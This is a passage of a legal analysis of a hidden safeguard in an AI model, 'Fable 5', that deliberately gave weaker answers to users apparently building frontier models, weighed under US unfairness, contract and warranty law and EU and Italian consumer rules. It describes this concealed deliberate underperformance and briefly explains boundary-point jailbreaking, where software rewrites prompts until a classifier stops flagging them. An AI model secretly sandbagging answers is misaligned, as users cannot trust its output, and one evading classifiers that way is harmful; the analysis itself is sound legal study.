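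The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada* (2012) gives this argument some support. A customer complained about an annual credit-card fee that the bank had disclosed in terms he accepted without reading. The court held that he could reasonably have avoided the fee, partly because he could still have cancelled the card after learning of it. On that reasoning, a customer's failure to read the terms does not automatically make an injury unavoidable.

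The comparison with *Davis* is limited because the terms there were part of the application, while Fable 5 customers could sign up without opening the system card. A cardholder also sees the fee on a statement and can then act, but nothing comparable appeared on a Fable 5 user's screen or bill.

Even a customer who knew the whole passage could not have told whether a particular answer was affected. ManageEngine (2026), a business-software vendor, describes a technology manager who gets a weak answer about machine-learning infrastructure. The manager could not tell from the answer whether the model had misunderstood the context, the request lacked detail, the task was too hard, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. ManageEngine recommends that firms track a model's performance over time, but says almost none do.

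Such tracking would probably not have helped in June, because Fable 5 was new and customers had no earlier results to compare. A firm could have sent the same request to a competitor's model, but a better answer would not have shown why Fable 5's was worse. Such a comparison is also close to the expert testing that the FTC considers too expensive to expect of consumers.

Whether the harm was avoidable therefore depends on the customer. A company that trained large language models and had read the card knew that its work was a target, so it could have avoided most of the harm by going elsewhere. A safety researcher or a hospital-software firm whose work was near the boundary could have been sure of avoiding the harm only by giving up Fable 5 for a much wider range of work. That seems a lot to ask of someone whose requests might never have triggered the safeguard. Customers who had not read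 the card had no warning unless they saw the news coverage.

### Whether the benefits required silence

Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. If the restriction worked, the public would benefit, including the customers it inconvenienced. The FTC might hesitate to second-guess a company on such a risk. But the statute refers to benefits "to consumers or to competition", and a restriction that holds back rival developers could reduce competition. The agency would have to decide how much weight to give a safety benefit that is uncertain and spread across the whole population.

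It might not need to settle that question if it challenged only the failure to disclose the restriction. It would then ask what Anthropic gained by hiding it. A visible fallback to Opus 4.8 would also have withheld Fable 5's full ability from people building frontier models, and Anthropic adopted one the same week. This is good evidence that most of the safety benefit did not depend on secrecy.

Keeping the safeguard hidden may still have had some advantages. Hidden safeguards are harder to probe, and Anthropic had said that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly. Narrower targeting would affect fewer harmless requests, and the FTC would have to count that as a benefit to the customers who make them.

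The size of that benefit is uncertain, though. A customer whose harmless request triggers a visible fallback still gets an answer from a capable model and can decide whether to try elsewhere. In the invented example, the hidden safeguard cost the firm $1,500 more than a full-strength answer, while a visible one would have cost $460 more. On those figures, hiding the safeguard would produce a net benefit only if a visible one affected more than three times as many requests. Anthropic, which is in the best position to know, has not published the request counts.

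Disclosure would have cost little. International Harvester had to write to hundreds of thousands of farmers, but Anthropic already had a system for notifying users about fallbacks. It could also have mentioned the fourth safeguard in its launch announcement without giving anyone feedback on individual requests. The cost of delaying the release until a visible safeguard was ready is harder to estimate, and evidence of that cost would help Anthropic most on this part of the test.

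The unfairness case is strong in showing that customers near the boundary could not avoid the harm, and fairly strong in showing that the benefits did not outweigh it. It is weak on substantial injury because the policy lasted such a short time. A similar safeguard that ran unnoticed for a year would be much harder to defend.

### Enforcement priorities and business customers

The FTC must also be willing to bring the case. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake product reviews, after concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case against Rytr had included an unfairness claim. The agency's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy shows its interest in companies that secretly steer their models' answers, but the proposal relies on a deception theory rather than unfairness.

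Anthropic's quick reversal would give the FTC another reason not to act. In *International Harvester*, the FTC rejected the argument that a company's voluntary correction had made the case moot, but it saw no need for an order. The FTC also cannot normally obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5 unless the company has broken an existing rule or order, or knew that the FTC had already found the practice unlawful in a case against someone else.

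The statute protects "consumers" but does not specify whether the term includes businesses. In *International Harvester*, the FTC treated the injured people as consumers, although most were farmers using work equipment. In *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), a federal court in Illinois held that small businesses and religious organisations could also be consumers. A small software firm would therefore have a reasonable claim to protection, but the claim would be less clear for a large AI laboratory that has its own lawyers and can negotiate its contract.

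### State unfairness tests

A private claim would depend on state law. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unfair business practices, but California courts have not agreed on a test for consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to the customer against the company's reasons for the practice. Others require the claim to rest on a policy found in a specific law, and still others use the FTC's three-part test.

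A Fable 5 claimant would probably prefer the balancing test, since it does not make avoidability a separate requirement. The requirement of a specific policy would be harder to meet, although the claimant could cite the state's laws against misleading customers. Under any of the tests, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The unfairness argument also failed in *Kahn*, which is discouraging because that complaint about mid-period changes broadly resembled the FTC's complaint about AT&T's contracts.

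Connecticut courts still use the FTC's older criteria, which include whether conduct is immoral or unscrupulous. Critics' accusation that Anthropic engaged in secret sabotage could therefore carry more weight there than under the federal test, which does not count moral disapproval as an injury. Massachusetts allows businesses to sue each other over unfair practices if the conduct took place primarily and substantially within the state. A statute of that kind would remove one of the main obstacles that a developer with a plainly commercial account faces under California's consumer law, but the location requirement could be hard to meet against a company based in San Francisco.

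## Contract law: whether the documentation binds the user or the company

A developer with a commercial account may have no consumer statute to rely on, but it has a contract with Anthropic. Anthropic could argue that customers agreed to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 because the system card described it. Customers could argue that Anthropic promised a better product than it delivered. Both arguments depend on which documents are part of the contract. California law governs Anthropic's standard terms for American customers, so court decisions applying that law matter most.

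### How customers agree to terms online

A person can accept a contract online without reading it if they had adequate notice of its terms and did something that showed agreement. Courts have developed this rule mostly in disputes over whether customers had agreed to arbitration.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users downloaded free software by clicking a button. The only reference to the licence was further down the page, visible only if they scrolled. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that they had not accepted the licence, because a reasonably careful person would not have known it existed.

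A visible link may not be enough either. Kevin Nguyen ordered two discounted tablets from Barnes & Noble, which then cancelled the order. Every page of the company's website had a link to its terms of use, and at checkout the link was close to the button that customers clicked. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the arbitration clause in those terms because the company had not told customers that the terms would bind them or asked them to do anything to accept.

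In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit set out a two-part test for whether website terms bind a customer who did not actually know about them. The company must display a reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer must take some action that unambiguously shows agreement. The websites in *Berman* failed both parts because they displayed the notice in tiny grey type and did not tell users that clicking "continue" meant accepting the terms.

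*Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) shows how strictly judges may apply the test. ClassPass, which sells access to gym classes, mentioned its terms on each of three sign-up screens. On one, it said customers agreed by "signing up", but the button was labelled "Continue". Two of the three judges held that a customer who had clicked through all the screens had not clearly accepted the terms. The third judge would have enforced the terms.

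Anthropic's terms of service could pass this test if its sign-up page has a clear notice beside the button customers click, but the system card could not, because customers do not click anything to accept it. In a closely parallel case, *Norcia v. Samsung* (2017), Samsung had put an arbitration clause in a 101-page safety and warranty brochure inside a phone's box, and the Ninth Circuit held that the buyer had not agreed to the clause by keeping the phone.

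Customers who had read section 1.5 of the card knew about the safeguard. But in that section Anthropic described what it would do, without telling readers that they would accept the safeguard by using Fable 5. Their knowledge would still matter, because they could hardly claim to have expected full-strength help with building frontier models.

### Documents outside the contract

A contract can include a separate document by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. In California, the reference must be clear, unequivocal and called to the other party's attention, the other party must consent to it, and the document must be known or easily available to them. The system card was easily available, which satisfies only the last requirement.

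Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover API customers and other businesses, incorporate other documents in the usual way, by naming them. The named documents include the usage policy, the list of supported countries and the data processing addendum, but not system cards. The terms also contain an entire-agreement clause, under which the terms and the incorporated documents are the parties' "entire understanding as to the Services' provision and use."

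That clause would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that customers accepted a restriction described only in the card, and hard for customers to treat the launch announcement as a contractual promise.

The clause has limits. California courts admit outside evidence to explain words that could reasonably have more than one meaning. In *Riverisland Cold Storage v. Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013), the state's Supreme Court held that a written agreement does not prevent a party from proving that the other side obtained it by fraud. A customer who alleged that Anthropic's announcement was fraudulent could therefore use it as evidence, but would have to prove more than a broken promise.

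Even if a customer's contract incorporated a system card, Anthropic could not change the contract simply by revising the card. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website without telling an existing customer. The Ninth Circuit held that the new terms did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

### The current terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

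Anthropic has one set of terms for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans, and another for the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. The consumer terms date from October 2025 and the commercial terms from June 2025. Both were still in place in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Consumer Terms* and *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, two pages from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

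Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) do not mention system cards. Users must follow any "guidelines or supplemental terms" the company posts on the service, but a system card fits that description poorly because it mostly describes the model and Anthropic's own conduct. The company reserves the right to modify, suspend or discontinue the service, in whole or in part, "at any time without notice to you", and disclaims liability for doing so.

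The commercial terms contain no comparable general right to change the service. They allow Anthropic to suspend access to all or part of it for listed reasons, including a reasonable belief that the customer is breaking the rules. Anthropic must then make reasonable efforts to give written notice. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which form part of the commercial contract, include a clause on specially designated models, but it only allows the company to keep and review customers' traffic, not to make answers worse.

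Anthropic's commercial terms list "Documentation" as part of the "Services," but this does not help customers much. Anthropic does not promise that the model will match its documentation, and it provides all the services "as is." Read literally, that disclaims the accuracy of the documentation too.

OpenAI has gone further for business customers, warranting in its May 2025 services agreement that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". The agreement defined documentation to include any such material that OpenAI makes public, so a system card could plausibly qualify.

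| Terms | Role of documentation | Changes and limits | Warranty | Main cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer (October 2025) | No role for system cards | May change or suspend the service at any time without notice | None; "as is" | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, commercial (June 2025) | Part of the "Services" | May suspend access for listed reasons, with reasonable efforts to give notice | None on quality; "as is" | 12 months' fees |
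| OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) | Users must comply with it | May update the service from time to time | None; "as is" | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Service must materially conform to it | Must notify customers of updates that materially reduce functionality | Conformity with documentation; otherwise "as is" | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

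A newer version of OpenAI's business agreement took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the agreement's rule that a customer notified of a material reduction has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. Customers can use this right only if OpenAI notifies them of the reduction.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, mention documentation only to require that users follow it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also require API customers to follow its developer documentation. Such clauses let a company enforce its documentation against customers without promising that its product will match what the documentation says.

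Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) require anyone who uses the Gemini models through the API to accept the company's general API terms as well. The November 2020 version of those general terms included "terms within the accompanying API documentation" in the contract (Google, 2020). That wording could cover a usage rule in a developer guide, but it probably does not turn every factual description in the guide into a contract term. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Google makes no commitments about "the specific functions of the services."

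Google's general terms of May 2024, which apply to its consumer products, were more generous. Google promised to provide services with reasonable skill and care, and to give reasonable advance notice of material changes that harm users. It made an exception for urgent situations such as preventing abuse, and a company could cite that exception to defend a safety intervention.

### Product descriptions as promises

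Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods or describing them, if the statement or description becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Opinions and general praise do not create a warranty.

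Technical documents can contain binding promises. In *Weinstat v. Dentsply* (2010), dentists had bought an ultrasonic cleaning device whose directions described the procedures it was suitable for. They alleged that it was unsafe for some of those procedures because bacteria built up in its water lines. The California Court of Appeal held that the directions could create an express warranty even though buyers received them only after agreeing to buy the device. The dentists did not have to prove that they had relied on the directions.

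*Norcia* and *Weinstat* together suggest that a product document can bind the company that wrote it without binding the customer. The company chose to describe its product in the document, but the customer does not accept new obligations just by receiving it.

The system card would be an awkward basis for a warranty claim about Fable 5. A customer could cite Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully", but the same passage disclosed that some answers would be less effective, and a court would read the two together. The card would be more useful to a customer whose work fell outside the safeguard's stated scope. Weakening an ordinary data-processing script, for example, would contradict Anthropic's description of it.

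The developer guides give customers a better argument. They stated that Fable 5 "offers the same capabilities" as Mythos 5 and listed three restricted areas. These were factual descriptions addressed to people deciding how to build on the model. Under a warranty like OpenAI's, a customer could argue directly that the product did not conform to the guides. Anthropic would answer that section 1.5 was also documentation and that Fable 5 behaved as that section described. An arbitrator would then have to decide which document a customer could reasonably rely on.

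### Disclaimers and the limits of sales law

Under section 2-316 of the UCC, an express warranty prevails over a disclaimer if the two cannot reasonably be read together. For example, a seller who describes a tractor as having four-wheel drive cannot avoid that promise by selling it "as is." But this protection is subject to the rules on outside evidence, so an entire-agreement clause may keep a description in an advertisement out of the contract.

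Sellers can more easily exclude implied warranties, which the law adds even if the seller says nothing. The main one is merchantability, a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A written disclaimer of it must mention merchantability and be conspicuous. Under section 1-201, a disclaimer is conspicuous if the seller presented it so that a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. Phrases such as "as is" can also exclude implied warranties if they make the exclusion plain to the buyer.

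Anthropic's disclaimers mention merchantability and are in capital letters, which the company explains in its consumer terms as a way "to make sure that you see it." A court would probably find the disclaimers conspicuous within the terms, but a customer could still argue that the sign-up process gave too little notice of the terms themselves. The paragraph in the system card could not disclaim the warranty of merchantability because it does not use the word "merchantability."

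The UCC's warranty rules may not apply to Fable 5, because they are in Article 2, which covers goods, meaning movable things. Courts have often extended Article 2 to software that a customer buys and installs, as the Ninth Circuit did in *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985). A Fable 5 customer receives answers from Anthropic's computers but no copy of the model, so a judge would probably treat the contract as one for services.

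The customer would then lose the implied warranty of merchantability and the statutory rule that favours express warranties over disclaimers. A definite promise would still be enforceable under ordinary contract law, but the customer would have to show that it was part of the agreement. Anthropic's consumer terms provide that the features of a subscription "will be described in the order process", so a subscriber could show this much more easily for a statement on the purchase page than for one in a launch post. The contract claim over advertised usage in *Kahn* has survived a motion to dismiss.

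### Good faith and secret limits at full price

Every contract in California contains an implied duty of good faith, which forbids one party from depriving the other of the agreement's benefits. The duty matters most when a contract gives one side a discretionary power. A provider whose contract lets it limit its service could be acting in bad faith if it does so secretly and continues to charge the full price.

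Anthropic charged API customers the same price per token for weakened answers. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, compares this to a petrol station that charges a driver for premium fuel but supplies regular because it disapproves of the customer. The comparison captures what API customers lost, but the driver bought a specific grade of fuel, while they bought access to a model whose answers vary in quality, under terms that promise no particular level.

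California courts do not let the implied duty of good faith override an express right. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), a tenant asked permission to sublet, and the landlord used a clause in the lease to end the tenancy and take the profit. The state's Supreme Court found no bad faith, because the lease expressly allowed this. Anthropic could make the same argument against subscribers, who had agreed that it could change the service without notice.

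*Locke v. Warner Bros.* (1997) is more helpful to customers. The film studio had agreed to pay the director Sondra Locke for the first chance to consider her projects, but could reject any of them. Locke presented evidence that the studio had decided in advance never to work with her. The California Court of Appeal held that Warner could reject projects it honestly disliked, but could not refuse to consider them while appearing to carry out the deal.

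A claimant could compare the hidden safeguard to Warner's alleged pretence. Anthropic may have been free to refuse help with frontier-model development, but it supplied a deliberately weakened answer that looked like an ordinary one. Anthropic would reply that it had a genuine safety reason and had published the policy, while Warner allegedly concealed its decision from Locke. Safety was a better reason than personal hostility, but it did not explain why Anthropic needed to charge full price for the weakened answer.

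The good-faith argument is stronger for API customers than for subscribers. The commercial terms give Anthropic no general power to modify the service without notice, and API customers pay for each request. Subscribers have agreed to a much broader power and pay a fixed fee for many uses. The court's dismissal of the good-faith claim in *Kahn* is also discouraging for subscribers. Neither group has an easy case, because good faith protects the benefits of an existing bargain and cannot add a promise of quality that the contract leaves out.

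### The ban on building competing models

Anthropic could also argue that the affected customers broke the contract first, by violating its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. In California, a plaintiff suing for breach must normally show that they performed their own obligations or were excused from doing so, and a serious breach can release the other party from its duties.

The argument depends on which terms the customer accepted. The ban in the commercial terms is narrower than the one in the consumer terms, and covers building "a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models." A company that trained a small model to sort hospital records would have a good argument that it did not compete with Claude, even if its code closely resembled a frontier developer's.

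Even the narrower wording could cover many businesses. Mkotlikov points out that Anthropic now sells Claude Cowork, a general office agent, and that the legal-software companies Harvey and Legora build on Claude while competing with Cowork's legal features. Read literally, the ban might put some of Anthropic's paying customers in breach. A court might hesitate to read it that way after Anthropic had knowingly accepted their money, although under both sets of terms Anthropic does not waive a rule by failing to enforce it.

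Customers whom Anthropic's classifier flagged by mistake had broken nothing, so the ban gives Anthropic no defence against them. The commercial terms do protect Anthropic when it suspends a customer on a reasonable belief that later proves wrong. But it would have to show that an automatic flag amounted to a reasonable belief, and that making answers worse counted as suspending "any portion" of the service. If it succeeded on the second point, it would have a duty to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, which is hard to reconcile with a safeguard designed to be invisible.

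A court would have much less sympathy for customers who really were building competing models. Anthropic could have suspended them, ended the contract or sued, but that does not mean it could keep the contract going, charge for each request and secretly withhold part of the performance. In *S & R Corporation v. Jiffy Lube* (1992), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia explained that a party facing a breach can either stop performing and treat the contract as over, or continue and sue for damages. It cannot stop performing and keep taking the contract's benefits. That case concerned a franchisee that withheld royalties while using the company's brand. It does not bind California courts, but the principle is general.

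Anthropic could answer that it was still performing the contract because customers received usable answers. It also had a practical reason not to alert people who were deliberately breaking its rules. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking, an attack published by the UK's AI Security Institute in which software repeatedly rewrites a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. A visible refusal gives the software that feedback. This is a better reason to withhold details of how the classifier works than to bill for weakened output. Anthropic could have suspended the offending account, which would have revealed that it had detected a violation but not which prompt had triggered the decision.

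### *Pascual v. Anthropic*

A pending case may show how courts treat complaints about paying full price for a worse service. Drecksler (2026) reported in *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* that Isabelo Pascual had sued in the Northern District of California, alleging that Anthropic kept collecting full fees while subscribers received less than they had paid for. The proposed class covers people who bought Pro or Max subscriptions directly from the company between March 4 and May 6, 2026.

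The complaint has two parts. One concerns a change on March 26 that made customers use up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times on weekdays. The other concerns Claude Code, the programming tool whose decline had already drawn complaints before the release of Fable 5. Anthropic had acknowledged three separate causes in April, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported:

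| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium | Faster answers at the expense of quality |
| March 26 | Update with a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetful, erratic behaviour; allowances ran out faster |
| April 16 | Instruction limiting text between the model's actions to 25 words | Measurably worse code; withdrawn after four days |

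Anthropic fixed the problems by April 20 and reset all subscribers' usage limits three days later. On May 6 it raised the limits and ended the rule for busy periods. According to the suit, it gave no refunds for the earlier weeks. A court could treat the reset as partial compensation, but it would have been worth little to subscribers who had already cancelled.

*Pascual* also involves a disclosure that customers could easily miss. Before Anthropic published its full explanation, executives attributed the decline to deliberate changes and said the company had announced them in its public changelog. A company can accurately record a change in a changelog, as in a system card, without most subscribers seeing it.

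The case differs from the Fable 5 dispute in the company's purpose. Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort to make Claude Code faster, and the worst of the other effects came from a bug. It has said that it does not purposely degrade its models. With Fable 5, however, it openly planned to make certain answers less useful. Pascual's class may find it easier to prove a loss, because the decline lasted for weeks and affected a product that many people used daily.

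The court does not appear to have ruled on Pascual's claims as of early December 2026. Anthropic will probably rely on its right to change subscription features and its "as is" disclaimer. A ruling on whether those clauses let Anthropic charge full price for a degraded service would be useful in a case about hidden safeguards, although Pascual is not challenging one.

### What consumers could recover

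Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause or class-action waiver, which is why Kahn and Pascual could bring proposed class actions in court. This matters because the losses are too small for most people to sue over individually. If a court valued a decline in quality at a fifth of the subscription price, a customer paying $200 a month would be owed about $80 for two months of poor service, but only about $1.30 for the day or so before Anthropic announced that it would make the Fable 5 safeguard visible.

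For that customer, the cap of six months' fees would be $1,200, far above the loss. The more serious obstacle is a separate clause excluding Anthropic's liability for both direct and indirect damages to the fullest extent the law allows. If courts enforced it literally, subscribers would have little contractual remedy for anything. However, consumers cannot waive their rights under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act.

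California courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that excuse a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule applies to clauses that limit damages as well as those that eliminate them. The rule does not cover a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. A Fable 5 customer who wanted to avoid Anthropic's limits on damages would therefore need to prove something beyond the breach, such as fraudulent concealment.

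OpenAI's American consumers must take disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account, though they can still use small claims court. If at least 25 people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, OpenAI can have the arbitrator handle them in batches of up to 50. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law overrides state rules against class waivers in arbitration agreements like these. A consumer's best way to avoid arbitration may be to show under *Berman* and *Chabolla* that they never agreed to the clause. European consumers may be able to challenge some of these terms under the law on unfair contract terms.

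### What API customers could recover

Businesses on Anthropic's standard commercial terms must try to settle a dispute for 45 days and then arbitrate it individually, in San Francisco if they are American. They cannot join a class action. They also cannot recover lost profits, indirect losses or the cost of buying a substitute service, and their remaining damages cannot exceed the fees they paid in the previous 12 months.

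The invented firm that trained hospital models lost $1,040 because of Anthropic's silence: $350 in extra model fees, $540 in staff time and $150 in rented computers. The fees are the clearest direct loss, and Anthropic would argue that the rest was indirect. Even if an arbitrator disagreed, the cap would be $500, assuming the firm had bought nothing else from Anthropic that year. Bringing the case would probably cost more than any award.

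A customer with a similar complaint against OpenAI under the May 2025 agreement would also have to arbitrate, but the liability cap would not apply to wilful misconduct. A provider that deliberately weakened an answer and hid it would have to explain why this was not wilful. Anthropic's commercial cap has no such exception, so its customers would have to rely on California's general rule against excusing fraud and wilful injury.

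A deployer may owe its customer more than it can recover from Anthropic. If it promised a hospital reliable software and a hidden safeguard weakened the code, the hospital could claim the full loss from the deployer, but the deployer could recover only the limited amount its contract with Anthropic allowed. The hospital would normally have no contract with Anthropic. The commercial terms require the deployer to warn its users that outputs may be false or incomplete, but that warning concerns ordinary errors and would give the hospital no reason to suspect deliberate weakening.

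### What large customers can negotiate

A large company can change these results before it signs. Anthropic's commercial terms allow written amendments signed by both parties. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, an order form takes priority over the standard terms, and later updates to those terms generally do not affect orders already signed. In a 2024 contract for government buyers, OpenAI agreed that material changes to its policies would bind the customer only if the customer consented.

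An enterprise customer worried about hidden safeguards could ask for a warranty that the model matches named documents, including the system card as of the signing date. It could also require notice before the provider restricts a type of work the customer has identified, and ask that the liability cap not apply if the provider deliberately weakens the model without disclosing it. The card would then have a definite role in the contract, and later revisions to it would not change the terms unless the customer agreed.

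Negotiation can also work against the customer. A company that asks detailed questions about the system card will find it harder to argue later that it did not know what the card disclosed. If its lawyers accept a clause that allows hidden interventions, perhaps in return for a lower price, arguments based on good faith or the rules on online assent are unlikely to help it.

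## Misleading omissions under European, British and Australian law

European consumer law directly addresses facts published where customers are unlikely to find them. It can treat a company as having omitted information that it hides, words unclearly or supplies too late. These rules apply regardless of the contract's terms, so Anthropic's disclaimers and entire-agreement clause would matter much less than in an American contract claim.

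### The test in Article 7

Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, bans misleading omissions. Information is material if the average consumer needs it, in the circumstances, to make an informed "transactional decision". A company breaks the rule if it leaves out material information, or provides it in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner", and this is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

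A transactional decision includes whether to buy a product, keep it, pay for it or use a contractual right. Information can therefore be material even after the sale. A Claude subscriber who learned partway through a month that some answers were deliberately weaker might cancel, or use another company's model for that kind of work. Authorities can act without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault.

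The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, authorities consider the average member of that group instead.

Article 7 allows for limits of space or time in the medium, and for anything the company did to inform consumers by other means. In *Ving Sverige* (2011), a case about a newspaper advertisement for flights to New York, the Court of Justice accepted that a seller may sometimes give only some of a product's main characteristics and refer readers to its website for the rest. Anthropic could cite that ruling, since its launch announcement linked to the system card. But the announcement was a web page with room for another sentence, and it described three other safeguards at length.

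The system card has another weakness as a consumer disclosure. According to the directive's preamble, the rules do not address communications made primarily for purposes other than influencing consumers' decisions about products, such as annual reports for investors. Anthropic might say that it wrote the system card primarily for people who follow its risk assessments. That argument could protect Anthropic from a claim that the card itself was misleading, but would make it harder to argue that the card informed consumers.

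A claimant could also use Article 6, on misleading actions. It applies to presentation that is likely to deceive "even if the information is factually correct", so it could cover the impression that Anthropic's list of three safeguards was complete. The allowance for limited space does not help a company under Article 6. *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) concerned television subscriptions advertised at a monthly price with a further charge every six months. The Court of Justice held that the time limits of a medium are irrelevant under that article.

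The European Commission's December 2021 guidance on the directive has a section on dark patterns. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* quotes its main point, that the directive applies to unfair practices "regardless of their classification." A manipulative design can be misleading or aggressive, or can breach the professional care a company owes consumers, and the authority does not have to show intent to manipulate. The guidance isn't binding, but it makes the American argument over whether silence on the screen is a "design" less important, because Article 7 covers the silence either way.

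### What three chatbots showed Italian users

Italy's AGCM has applied these rules to AI in three cases about hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements in a model's answers. These cases are the closest regulatory precedent for a disclosure that exists but is hard to find. They involved the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral AI, and Scaleup, a Turkish company whose NOVA AI app gives access to other companies' models.

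| Service | Warning in the chat window when the case began | Warning elsewhere | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated, for reference only", in English | Terms of use, in English | April 2, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| Mistral's Le Chat | None | Help centre, in English and French; terms of service, in English | June 3, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| NOVA AI | None | None | May 30, 2025 | April 21, 2026 |

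DeepSeek's terms warned that outputs "may contain errors or omissions" and told users not to treat them as professional advice. The AGCM's opening notice, reproduced in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025) by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, explains why this was not enough. Users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and click a link under "Legal & Safety" to reach the terms. The short line in the chat window was too generic to alert an average consumer to hallucinations, and it stayed in English even when the conversation was in Italian.

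DeepSeek replied that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it was working to reduce them. It also argued that users already had sufficient warning, both below the input box and inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, but the second notice was just as vague as the first.

Mistral's case is the most useful for judging a system card, because the company had published a clear warning. A page in its help centre stated that Le Chat "can occasionally respond with incorrect answers or facts" and recommended checking them. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025) reproduces the AGCM's account that computer users had to go through four screens to find this page and app users could not reach it from the app. The terms of service contained only a general disclaimer that the service might not be free of errors, and to read them app users had to log in, open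 their profile, go to the settings and select the terms.

The AGCM considered information about the risk of false answers essential to an informed choice between Mistral and its competitors. Without a warning, people might choose Le Chat in the mistaken belief that they could rely on it fully, and might then make other decisions about their health or money based on its answers. The homepage and the registration and login pages gave no warning. The information in the help centre and the terms was not enough, because it did not appear on the first screen and users had to search for it.

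Mistral contested almost all of this. According to the AGCM's decision of February 17 (AGCM, 2026), the company argued that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate, that a pop-up had presented its terms to every new user, and that Le Chat's answers generally advised users to check them where necessary. It also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before May 29, 2025, when it began promoting the service in Italy with the telephone company Iliad. The AGCM did not rule on these arguments.

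A second part of the NOVA AI case has had less attention but is closer to a safety intervention. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the AGCM objected that Scaleup gave confusing information about which models its customers could use. Scaleup mentioned only ChatGPT and Gemini in some places and added Claude and DeepSeek in others. It also did not give detailed information about the versions in its paid plans, so customers could not judge what a subscription was worth. The AGCM treated the identity of the model as something consumers need to know before they pay.

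The AGCM also held that choosing a chatbot is a transactional decision even when the service is free. Users of Claude's free plan could therefore rely on the same rules as subscribers.

### What the companies promised

All three companies offered commitments, and the AGCM made them binding. Each company's main commitment was to keep a notice in Italian visible in the chat window.

DeepSeek agreed to put a line below its input box warning users that answers may contain inaccuracies and telling them always to check. It also agreed to show this warning on the registration page, above the button that creates an account, and to add a further notice inside answers to medical, legal or financial questions. It would translate its terms and try to reduce hallucinations through better training data and access to current sources. In its decision of December 16, the AGCM (2025) explained that it preferred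 the new wording because it invited users to check answers and made clear that they could be inaccurate, whereas DeepSeek had previously told users only that answers were for reference. DeepSeek had 90 days to make the changes.

Mistral's notice is shorter. Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, the form setting out the company's commitments, gives the website text as "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." The app has less room, so its version is "Possible errors in answers. Learn more." The notice sits directly below the chat bar, in larger type and with stronger contrast than an earlier version that Mistral introduced during the investigation. "Learn more" links to the terms of service, now in Italian and with a fuller explanation. Mistral also promised to link to those terms on its registration and login pages and in the app stores, and to translate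 its whole website within four months.

The shortened app notice shows how space limits work in practice. Mistral could cut the sentence to fit a phone screen and move the detail behind a link, but it kept the essential warning visible.

PPC Land (2026) reports that Scaleup agreed to display similar warnings in the chat interface and at registration, to describe NOVA AI as a single interface to several models, and to show what each plan included before customers paid. Scaleup had 60 days to comply. AGCM announced all three outcomes on April 30 in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

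### How much weight the Italian cases carry

The AGCM closed each case without finding an infringement. The commitments bind the company that gave them, and the AGCM can fine the company €10,000 to €10 million for breaking them. If the company breaks them repeatedly, the AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. The AGCM can also reopen a case if the facts change or the company supplied misleading information.

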